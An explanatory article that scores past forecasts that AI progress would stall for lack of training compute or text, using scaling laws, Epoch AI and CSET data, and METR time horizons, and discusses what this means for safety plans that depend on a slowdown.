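# Forecasts that AI progress would stall, how they turned out, and the safety plans that count on a slowdown

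## What AI progress runs on, and what a bottleneck argument claims

Since at least 2018, analysts have forecast that progress in artificial intelligence would soon slow for lack of training text, computer chips, electricity, money, or good ideas for algorithms. Each forecast relies on a *bottleneck argument*, an argument that AI progress will slow because one input it needs cannot grow fast enough. Whether these arguments are right matters to people outside the industry because some proposals for making AI safe, or for governing it, work only if progress falls below its current trend, and a bottleneck is one reason to expect that it will.

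### Compute, data and algorithms

The leading AI systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means showing the network examples and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to improve its predictions. For a language model, the examples are mostly text, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the task is to predict the next token. Training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which researchers count in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the total used to train a model is its *training compute*. Running the finished model for users takes additional computing power, called *inference compute*.

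Compute depends on chips, electricity, data centers and the money to pay for them. According to *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, the training compute of the largest models was doubling about every seven months and the cost of training them about every ten. Cost grew more slowly because hardware improved. Spending has kept rising since. Claude's developer, Anthropic, paid almost $10 billion for computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *AI scaling*, a running collection of industry data from the research institute Epoch AI.

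Progress also depends on methods, which include the design of the network, the training recipe and the choice of data. Better methods raise *algorithmic efficiency*, the ability that a given amount of compute yields. CNAS estimated that algorithmic efficiency for language models doubled every eight to nine months, so the compute needed for a given performance halved in that time. *Effective compute* is compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. On CNAS's figures, it was doubling about every four months.

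A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that relates these inputs to the model's *loss*, roughly its average surprise at the next token. Lower is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of training compute with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and separated the effect of a model's size from the effect of its data:

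$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP. The 1.69 is an estimate of the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The middle term is the loss added by too small a model, and the last is the loss added by too little data.

Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a size penalty of 0.05, a data penalty of 0.25 and a loss of 1.99, so most of its avoidable loss came from too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues then used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it penalties of 0.08 and 0.16 and a loss of 1.94. This better balance of size and data raised the score on MMLU, a large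 multiple-choice exam for language models, to 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher's.

By the same formula, if the world's text had run out at 300 billion tokens, a model of any size would have kept the 0.25 data penalty, and its loss could not have fallen below about 1.94, about the loss Chinchilla reached. Kaplan and colleagues had already reported that results improve predictably while model size and data grow together, and that returns diminish once either is held fixed. The formula's exact constants are less reliable than its shape. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, estimated the constant 406 at about 482, with a wide margin of error. The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter has held up better, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) recovered it under three ways of counting parameters.

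### How researchers measure progress

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, but most people want to know what the model can do. Researchers now rely on two other measures of ability.

METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI's *time horizon* as the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and records how long they take. It then runs the AI on the same tasks and fits a curve of success rate against human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but it could not do every task of that length. On tasks that take an expert between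 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Estimates of how fast time horizons are growing are more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier for AI systems than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

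The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, and estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the pattern of results. The units are arbitrary, with Epoch AI setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and when the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Developers can tune their models to popular benchmarks, which inflates some scores.

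In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of Globaia's chart of Epoch's data, where the record was 174. That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to a press report of the results, which Faisal (2026) relayed the same month in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks that AI can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

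Work that calls for judgment is further behind. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. So any claim about whether AI progress has slowed needs to specify which ability it covers.

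### The four steps

Most bottleneck arguments have the same skeleton.

1. Demand for some input grows exponentially.
2. Supply of that input grows more slowly.
3. The two curves therefore cross at some date.
4. From that date on, AI progress slows.

A 2022 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argued in this way about the rising cost of training compute.

Suppose supply is now *R* times demand, and that each year demand multiplies by *a* and supply by *b*. Demand catches up with supply after ln *R* / (ln *a* − ln *b*) years. With invented but reasonable numbers (supply a hundred times demand, demand growing fourfold a year, supply growing by half), that takes 4.7 years. If supply turns out to be ten times larger than anyone thought, it takes only 2.3 years longer. This is a large part of why bottleneck arguments persuade people. Fast exponential growth in demand overtakes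 almost any supply quite soon, so an analyst can be badly wrong about the size of the supply without changing the conclusion much. CNAS concluded on general grounds of this sort that the growth of training compute could not continue indefinitely, which is surely true, but this does not establish whether growth will stop soon enough to matter. Epoch AI examined potential bottlenecks up to 2030, in a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, and judged each of them likely to be surmountable.

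Projections of how much data AI training will need are less certain than they look, because they assume that the current training recipe will stay in use. The recipe that Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 called for about 3.5 times as much data for a hundredfold increase in compute. The recipe that Hoffmann and colleagues later proposed in its place called for ten times as much data for the same increase.

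If the curves do cross, use of the input can't keep growing at its old rate. The argument that progress will then slow also assumes that nothing else makes up the difference, and several things might. Developers can use more of another input instead (*substitution*), as when they generate training data to replace human text. They can also find methods that need less of the scarce input, or outbid other users for it. And AI systems can themselves improve AI methods, a *software feedback loop* that requires no new hardware.

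Demand for AI computing power has recently appeared to outgrow supply, much as a bottleneck argument requires, yet AI progress has sped up. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, slower than during a surge in 2023. In May 2026 it found that demand for tokens, the text that models process and produce, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve it. Epoch AI's figures also show the top ECI score rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It had gained only about 4 points in the fifteen months between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. The faster gains came with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and so use more inference compute on each question.

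Two other figures from Epoch help explain how AI kept progressing through the chip shortage. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they could grow their compute faster than the world total by taking a larger share. In the year to late 2026, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while computing power grew 2.6-fold. The shortage may still have slowed progress, but these figures show that a forecaster can be right about supply and demand and wrong about progress.

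### Walls, drags and chosen slowdowns

"Slows" in the last step covers both a *wall*, which stops progress in the measured ability, and a *drag*, which only lowers its rate. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, data that grows more slowly than before is a drag. If data stops growing altogether, it becomes a wall because the loss can't fall below a certain level, at least until somebody changes the recipe.

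When one input hits a bottleneck but the others are still growing, progress looks much more likely to slow than to stop. At the CNAS rates, compute doubles every seven months and algorithmic efficiency every eight or nine, so effective compute doubles about every four. If compute grew half as fast, effective compute would still double about every five months. If compute stopped growing entirely, it would double every eight or nine. This calculation overstates what algorithms could contribute alone, because researchers need compute to test new methods, and a long freeze on hardware would presumably slow algorithmic progress too.

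Slowdowns also differ in where they come from. A natural slowdown comes from supply or funding: chip factories can't keep up, a utility has no power to sell, investors stop paying. A chosen slowdown comes from a company's own policy, a law or a treaty. The difference shows most when the slowdown ends. During a chip shortage nobody has spare chips. During an agreed pause in training, factories may go on delivering and researchers may go on finding better methods, and the result is an *overhang*, unused capacity that permits a sudden jump when the restraint ends. (A funding drought could leave something similar behind, in the form of idle data centers.)

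US export controls on advanced chips are both a policy choice by Washington and a shortage for Chinese developers. CNAS expected the controls to slow those developers. It projected that by 2027 a developer limited to older chips might pay about ten times as much for a given training run, but would still reach frontier abilities two to three years after they first appeared, as long as algorithmic improvements remained widely available.

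Safety planners care about this because their work has a long *lead time*, the time between deciding to build something (a data center, a law, a safeguard) and having it in use. Research into controlling AI systems takes years, as does passing a law or setting up an agency to enforce it. AI moves quickly by comparison, and even close observers misjudge the pace. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) described guessing in January that the longest 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from five, and Cotra already thought the forecast was much too conservative.

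If a law takes two years to write and bring into force, and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will be about a hundred times longer when the law takes effect than when drafting began. A horizon of one working week would have grown to two working years. CNAS argued for starting early, since a government that waits for concrete harms will almost certainly regulate too late. Another approach is to count on progress slowing down, or to make it slow down. A *slowdown-dependent plan* is one that reaches its goal only if AI progress becomes slower than its current trend. A crossing date is not enough to support such a plan, because progress in the dangerous abilities must slow by enough, before those abilities arrive, and stay slow until the law or safeguard is in use.

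## Turning a bottleneck argument into a forecast that can be scored

A reader can score a bottleneck argument only if it names an input, a quantity and a date. Many published arguments omit at least one of these. Most also combine several claims, so a forecaster who got one right can seem to have got them all right. Before scoring such an argument, the reader has to specify all three, separate the claim about the input from the claims that depend on it, decide what will count as a correct forecast, and list the ways around the shortage that the forecaster allowed for.

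The 2022 CSET report *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) makes a good worked example because it shows its arithmetic and most of its dates have passed. Lohn and Musser started from a trend that OpenAI had found four years earlier. The training compute of the largest models had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012, or growing about 11.5-fold a year. They priced this trend at Google's rates for renting its AI chips, about $450 per petaFLOPS-day. (A petaFLOPS-day is about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3,600 of them.) On the trend, the largest training run would cost over $450 million at the end of 2021, as much as the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023, and more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would still pass GDP by May 2027. A separate count of chips gave an earlier limit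 of December 2025, when a single model would need every AI chip in every cloud data center for three years.

### The input, the quantity and the date

Lohn and Musser forecast that the trend would break "within two to three years at the latest", which means by January 2025. No training run cost anything like US GDP in June 2026, but that doesn't count against them, because they never expected one to. They used that date, and December 2025, to show that the trend had to break sooner. Bottleneck arguments often include both a date at which the extrapolation becomes absurd and a date by which the forecaster expects something to change, and only the second is a forecast.

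The quantity can be a level or a growth rate. A level, such as the compute of the largest run on a given day, is easy to check, but a single unusual model can decide the result. A growth rate is closer to what the argument is about, but it takes years of data to estimate and depends on which models the scorer includes. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that compute for all notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, with no clear break in the trend. Among models that ranked in the top ten for compute when they came out, growth slowed around 2018 to about 4.2-fold a year. The later rate is 3.3-fold if the top ten includes two of DeepMind's Go-playing systems, which used most of their compute on simulated games.

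A scorer who used the broad set of models would find no slowdown. Lohn and Musser wrote about the most compute-intensive models, so the top ten is the fair set for scoring their forecast.

### Three claims in one

Lohn and Musser made an *input claim*, that growth in training compute would slow. They also made an *ability claim*, that progress would come less from scale and more from efficiency and application-specific models, because better algorithms and chips were unlikely to make up for all the lost growth. From these they drew a *policy claim*, that governments should prioritize attracting and training researchers over outspending rivals on computing power.

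Each of the three claims needs its own score, because the input claim is the easiest to get right and the policy claim is the one people act on. In an overall verdict, a correct claim about compute would count in favor of advice that may not follow from it. A single verdict would be simpler, though, and might suit a reader who only wants to know whether to trust the same forecasters again.

### Marks and substitutes

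Strict marks for scoring a forecast specify the size of a change as well as its direction. Planners should want strict marks, because a fall in growth from 11.5-fold to tenfold a year and a fall to no growth both break the trend but would have very different effects. Loose marks are fairer to a forecaster who gave only a direction. Lohn and Musser expected compute growth to slow rather than end abruptly but gave no new rate, so the marks below are loose. They also stay close to the 2022 wording, because anyone who sets marks after the event can easily pick thresholds that produce the answer they want.

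| Claim | Hit | Partial hit | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input: growth in training compute breaks from 11.5-fold a year | Clearly slower by January 2025 | Clearly slower, but only later | Still near 11.5-fold |
| Ability: progress turns from scale to efficiency and applications | Leading developers stop scaling up fast, and efficiency supplies most gains | They keep scaling up fast, but efficiency supplies most gains | They keep scaling up fast, and scale supplies most gains |
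| Policy: put talent ahead of compute | The advice follows from claims that came true | Part of it holds up on other grounds | All of it depends on a claim that failed |

The scorer also has to decide how to treat a forecast when the input runs short but progress continues by another route. If the score is meant to measure forecasting skill, a forecaster who named that route in advance deserves credit. But when the purpose is to judge whether a plan can count on a slowdown, continued progress is a miss, whatever the route.

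Lohn and Musser named several routes, including mixture-of-experts models, which combine many smaller networks and need less compute for their size. They also discussed less precise arithmetic, which they thought was near its practical limit, and pointed to AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system, which needed only a few weeks on 16 of Google's chips. Better algorithms had cut the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network, by a factor of 25 between 2012 and 2018, but the compute trend had risen 300,000-fold over the same period. Their list did not include the extra inference compute that reasoning models later relied on.

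### How the CSET forecast scored

The claim about inputs was correct. Epoch AI's 90% interval for compute growth after 2018 is 3.6-fold to 4.9-fold a year, far below the old trend of 11.5-fold. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits a simpler trend through twelve models from 2012 to 2026 and finds growth of about 3.5-fold a year. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about an eightieth of the compute that the old trend implied for that month.

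Predicting the slowdown took little foresight, though, because it had probably already happened. Epoch AI's 80% interval for when growth slowed runs from October 2016 to August 2019. Lohn and Musser noted that GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted for its release date, and wrote that a slowdown might have begun. The fall in the growth rate is also smaller than it looks, because OpenAI and Epoch AI counted different models. In Epoch AI's own data, compute for the top-ten models released up to June 2020 grew 6.9-fold a year, so on a like-for-like basis, growth fell from roughly sevenfold to fourfold a year.

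The cost projection depended heavily on that growth rate. By contrast, a tenfold error in the supply of chips would have moved Lohn and Musser's chip date by only a year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was a realistic price for training GPT-3. If costs grew 2.4-fold a year from there, the largest run would cost $30 trillion, about the size of the US economy, in roughly 2038.

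The ability claim is harder to score because Lohn and Musser named no measure of ability. A scorer using the Epoch Capabilities Index could reach either answer. The index's top score rose slowly from March 2023 to June 2024, which falls inside their window and looks like a slowdown, but it has risen much faster since.

Lohn and Musser did commit to a turn away from ever more compute, and it did not happen. Even fourfold growth a year multiplies compute by about a thousand in five years. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, more than a thousand times as much as GPT-3. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, compute at the frontier has grown since 2018 probably mainly because training clusters have more chips. Lohn and Musser had called the traffic between chips arguably the main obstacle to further scaling.

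Scale also continued to supply most of the gains. Epoch AI credited it with about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024, and CNAS's growth rates imply a share of a little over half. By the criteria in the table, the forecast missed, though fairly narrowly on CNAS's figures. CSET later softened its position. Its *Summary of Scaling AI* describes compute as growing at a reduced rate but calls scaling up a viable path to further progress.

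Lohn and Musser also made an estimate that can be checked directly against later evidence. They estimated that a future GPT-4 would take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days to train, about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and cost about $200 million. Epoch AI estimates that the real GPT-4 took 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. An error of a factor of two is very good for a forecast of this kind, but later research undermined the reasoning behind it. Lohn and Musser defined GPT-4 as a model with 17.5 trillion parameters and calculated the compute from the scaling laws of 2020, which implied only about 370 billion tokens of training text. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which Hoffmann and colleagues published later in 2022, would call for 350 trillion tokens and nearly a thousand times the compute.

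Readers could have used the same estimate to question the report's gloomier passages, because it implied that a large company could afford a training run more than a hundred times the size of GPT-3's. Even when an exponential trend is unsustainable, a lot of growth can remain after it breaks.

Slower growth in an input does not make it less important, and scarcity can make it more valuable. Lohn and Musser's advice to rank talent above compute therefore also depended on their claim about ability, which turned out to be wrong. A government that took the ranking literally would have had too little compute, which still mattered most.

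The policy claim was still partly right. Researchers did produce large efficiency gains, so the case for attracting them holds without the ranking. Lohn and Musser also urged governments to help outside researchers get access to the largest models, in case a few rich organizations came to control them. The case for that advice becomes stronger if scaling keeps improving models.

### The 2018 argument over the same trend

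People were already arguing about the trend before Lohn and Musser extrapolated it. The trend came from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known by its original title, "AI and Compute". OpenAI gave reasons the growth could last several more years: startups were designing chips for AI, researchers were finding ways to use more chips at once, and companies could switch the large fleets of hardware that served their users to training. But it concluded only that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would *not* continue in the short term, a claim that no outcome could refute.

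Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, was bolder and told a House committee that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five years on proven hardware. That forecast clearly missed, since GPT-4 used about 120 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had five and a half years earlier, and continuing the trend would have required about 500,000 times as much.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, replied by calculating how long the trend could last. The largest experiment, AlphaGo Zero, had cost about $10 million. If the trend continued, the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, after allowing for cheaper hardware. If the US government would spend at most 1% of GDP on one experiment, as it had on the Manhattan Project, the limit was $200 billion, and costs would reach it in five to six years. A private company with a $20 billion research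 budget would reach its limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years. Specialized chips that made compute a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 more years.

That forecast was correct, but it was easy to get right. Carey gave the range as an upper bound and said the trend might stop sooner, so an early stop counted in the forecast's favor, and only a decade of extraordinary growth could have refuted it.

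Carey's post also helps us estimate how much delay the slowdown caused. Carey calculated that if the trend held, the largest training run would reach about 7 million petaFLOPS-days by early 2022, which was one estimate of the computation needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years. Grok 4, released in July 2025, came close to that figure. Carey, and later Lohn and Musser, were therefore right to expect compute growth to slow, and the slowdown delayed a run of this size by about three and a half years.

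Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, read OpenAI's data more pessimistically. If compute had been growing faster than people realized, he argued, then each unit of it had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth would be harder to sustain. Unless something major changed, progress should slow down "pretty soon", and people should expect to be underwhelmed by how far AI had got by then.

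This was a fair reply to those who saw only grounds for excitement in the same chart, but as a forecast it can hardly be proved wrong. "Pretty soon" has no end date, and Garfinkel named no measure of progress. If the measure is growth in training compute, the slowdown had probably arrived by the time Garfinkel wrote. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scorer could have called the claim right in June 2024 but could call it wrong today. If no slowdown ever appears, a defender can say that it is still coming, or that something major did change. A testable version might predict that the top score on a named benchmark will rise less than half as fast in the five years to July 2023 as in the five years before.

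*On AI and Compute*, a forum post from March 2019, traced the disagreement to the lack of such a measure. The post treated an AI system's capability as its compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. If compute is higher than people thought, either the algorithms are worse than they thought or the capability is greater. Which conclusion to draw depends on how precisely anyone can observe capability. In the comments, the author admitted to judging capability largely by how impressive the major papers seemed.

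The same post nevertheless makes a claim that could have proved false. The author used a lower estimate of the brain's computing power than Carey's. By that lower estimate, a brain performs roughly 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in eighteen years. The author expected a project to use that much computation within five years, even if the trend slowed, and GPT-4 passed that mark in four years.

### A forecast with an either-or

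A forecast can contain many numbers and still be hard to score. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) reviewed 1,058 research papers and fitted curves relating performance to compute in image recognition, translation and three other areas. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, compute had grown with about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error rate took roughly 500 times the compute. Statistical theory suggested that a fourth power might be enough. At the observed rate, cutting the error from 11.5% to 5% would take 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP and cost about $100 billion.

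These figures include an input, a quantity and a measure of ability, but no date. A year later, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2021) added one in *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, projecting that the error rate would reach 5% by 2025 if recent gains continued. They did not expect anyone to pay to reach that rate. They wrote that either researchers would find far more efficient methods or progress would languish, and nearly any outcome would fit one of these two predictions.

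A reader can turn the argument into a scoreable forecast by comparing how much more efficient algorithms needed to become with how fast they were improving. The 2020 paper gives both numbers. Reaching 5% error on ImageNet would take 100,000 times more compute than the best systems then used, and three years of better algorithms were worth about a tenfold increase in compute. At that pace, algorithms alone would need fifteen years, so a more precise forecast would have been that error would stay above 5% until about 2035 unless budgets grew enormously or algorithms improved faster than before. That date depends on the curve used. An exponential curve fitted the data about as well, but on that curve the same target needed 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP, a hundred million times more than on the first.

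The either-or framing also left out the possibility of doing both. Leading developers went on to improve their methods and pay for far more compute, mostly for language models. Training Grok 4 took about a twentieth of the compute that Thompson and colleagues had priced at $100 billion.

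## Scoring the forecasts that training data would run out

In *Will we run out of data?*, written for Epoch AI in October 2022, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the world's stock of high-quality text at 4.6 to 17 trillion words and expected language models to use it up before 2026. Few bottleneck forecasts specify an input, a quantity and a date, as this one did. They revised the forecast in 2024, and people still cite the revised dates as evidence that AI is running out of data.

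### The 2022 forecast

To estimate the stock of high-quality text, Villalobos and colleagues added up digitized books (0.6 to 1.8 trillion words), scientific papers (0.6 to 1 trillion) and public computer code (the equivalent of 0.3 to 4.2 trillion). These sources made up 30 to 50% of the high-quality text in training sets at the time, and selected web pages made up the rest, so they scaled up the total to include such pages. They then extended the past growth of training sets and projected that it would exhaust this stock in mid-2024, with a 90% interval that ended in autumn 2025. They projected that lower-quality text would last until some time between 2030 and 2040.

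Their claim about ability was much looser. They wrote that if their assumptions held, data would become the main bottleneck and "we might see a slowdown in AI progress as a result". Because they said only "might", no outcome could refute the claim. They also warned that more data-efficient algorithms could make the projection wrong.

Demand for training text grew almost exactly as Villalobos and colleagues expected. The estimated stock of text was about 10 trillion tokens, and by 2024 the largest training sets were about that size. Meta's Llama 3.1 used 15.6 trillion in July 2024, according to the *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker*, a table of published figures for openly released models. Yet the text did not run out, and larger training sets followed. Their input claim was a miss because they underestimated how much text was suitable for training.

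### What moved the date

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) kept the title and moved the median date to 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Two findings from 2023 had raised their estimate of the supply. Penedo and colleagues had shown that carefully filtered ordinary web pages can train better models than curated collections do. Because the web is much larger than those collections, this finding alone multiplied the estimated stock by five. Muennighoff and colleagues had shown that a model can train on the same text several times with little loss, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five.

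The new estimate started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes of text per page and four bytes per token, that makes about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for uncertainty in each figure, Villalobos and colleagues arrived at a median of 510 trillion. They judged that 10 to 40% of this was good enough to train on, and that repeating it in training could have the effect of up to five times as much text. With middling values (a quarter of the text, multiplied by three), the *effective stock* is about 380 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's summary gives 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, while in the paper's main chart the lines for effective stock and training set size cross near 400 trillion.

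In 2024 the largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing about 2.4-fold a year. If the stock stays fixed at 400 trillion tokens, they reach it after ln(400/10) / ln 2.4 = 4.2 years, in 2028. The table shows the same calculation at the ends of the paper's ranges for the stock and the growth rate.

| Effective stock (tokens) | Growth of 1.9-fold a year | Growth of 2.4-fold a year | Growth of 3-fold a year |
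|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 3.7 years | 2.6 years | 2.1 years |
| 400 trillion | 5.9 years | 4.2 years | 3.3 years |
| 1,000 trillion | 7.4 years | 5.3 years | 4.2 years |

The uncertainty about growth matters about as much as the uncertainty about the stock. The revision raised the estimated stock thirtyfold, from 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion, but delayed the projected date of running out by less than four years. Web growth of 10% a year would add about six months. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that private messages and closed social media would add about a year and a half, though they doubted that developers could use them, for legal and privacy reasons.

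The date also depends on how developers train their models. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers often "overtrain" them, using more text than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the data would run out sooner as a result, in 2027 with fivefold overtraining and in 2025 with hundredfold.

The 2024 version was more explicit about ability and more optimistic. Villalobos and colleagues argued that after the text ran out, developers could keep enlarging their models, which would be worth up to a hundredfold increase in compute before progress leveled off. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the data penalty at 300 trillion tokens is only 0.04, a quarter of Chinchilla's, so more text could lower the loss by at most 0.04, though nobody knows how much ability those last few hundredths would add. Villalobos and colleagues expected that progress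 beyond 2030 would need new methods and that developers would find them.

That part got less attention in the press. Fortune (2024) reported that AI systems could soon run out of "what keeps making them smarter", and quoted Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author, comparing the situation to a gold rush that uses up a finite resource.

### Using the same text again

Muennighoff and colleagues found that, for the models and data they tested, training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on new text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarizes their result as showing that the gains from further compute fade rapidly after that, and new text is more useful. Later methods get more out of limited text. On the slowrun benchmark, which gives researchers 100 million tokens of web text and almost unlimited compute, strong regularization (techniques that discourage a network from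 memorizing) and ensembling (combining several networks) keep helping well past the point where ordinary training starts to overfit. But a large developer's training set is about 300,000 times bigger, so the result may not carry over.

There are reasons to expect a ceiling on what a fixed body of text can yield. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fits a single scaling law to cases where compute, data or model size is the limit, and in that law the number of effective tokens from a fixed text levels off. Large models may also gain less from repetition than small ones. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a trillion-parameter reasoning model, describes larger models using up the new information in a repetitive training set sooner than smaller ones do.

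### Text that models write

Developers also have models write training text, often by rewording existing pages. NVIDIA released a web dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens, including 1.9 trillion that models generated.

*It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several universities, tested a more extreme version. The researchers took about 58,000 Wikipedia articles and had models turn each passage into questions, reasoning and answers, until the text had grown about a hundredfold. They then used equal compute to train three models of 600 million parameters, one on the generated text, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs. The first beat the other two by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 points on open-ended ones, even after the other two got extra training in answering questions. It also came within five points of Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, a model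 of the same size trained on far more text, although it was well behind on tests of broad knowledge.

These models are small, and the generators learned to write from examples supplied by a much stronger model, which had itself learned from human text. So the experiment is good evidence that a developer can use far less human text to reach an ability that some model already has, but weaker evidence that generated text can improve the strongest models.

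The usual objection to generated text is *model collapse*. If each generation of models learns from the output of the last, errors accumulate and the output becomes less varied. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an essay on training data, gives a small example of this narrowing. When asked for a short story about a historic event, Claude wrote about the Lighthouse of Alexandria in three of four stories.

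The essay offers two remedies. The developer can give the model a real document to work from, so that the facts and the variety come from outside the model, or keep only output that passes a check, such as code that passes its tests. The PleIAs team used the first remedy and also randomly varied the type, difficulty, language and style of its questions. Microsoft's earlier Phi-1.5, which learned mostly from generated textbooks, had relied on a single template, and later Phi models went back to including web pages. Collapse therefore looks like a risk of generating text carelessly rather than a limit on generated text itself. Developers still guard against it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports removing mass-produced pages from the model's web data for this reason, and Microsoft AI tried to remove AI-written text altogether.

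### Pictures, video and checkable problems

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web's images were worth about 300 trillion tokens and its video about 1,350 trillion, at 30 tokens per image or second of video. Even if all of it were as useful as text, it would only about quadruple the raw stock of tokens on the indexed web and delay exhaustion by about twenty months. The Chinese developer Moonshot trained its text model K2 further on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, and the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes gains in both language and vision from training on the two together. These gains make images a useful supplement to text, but they don't show that images can replace it token for token.

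Reinforcement learning has done more to ease the limit on training data. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. The developer needs problems and a reliable checker, but doesn't need worked solutions written by people.

Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1 is unusually clean evidence that a model can improve without more text. Microsoft AI trained it on human-made data, used no text from language models in pretraining and copied nothing from other companies' models. The model had seen no worked examples of AI reasoning when reinforcement learning began. Its scores then climbed over thousands of steps, and the finished model answered 97% of the questions correctly on AIME 2025, a difficult high-school mathematics competition.

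Reinforcement learning uses a lot of computing power. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot trained K2 in real and simulated environments. A year later, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated virtual computers in which a model can act) while training and evaluating K3, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Reinforcement learning therefore eases the shortage of text but increases the demand for chips and good problems.

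Villalobos and colleagues deserve partial credit for predicting this. In 2024 they expected models would eventually have to learn from interacting with the world, and they noted that generated data already worked reliably in mathematics and coding.

### "Peak data" and the training sets that followed

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the world had reached "peak data". A few weeks later Elon Musk claimed that AI had exhausted all human data for training. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* quotes both to rebut them. At the time, the press was reporting that new models had disappointed their makers, and many people took the remarks as an explanation.

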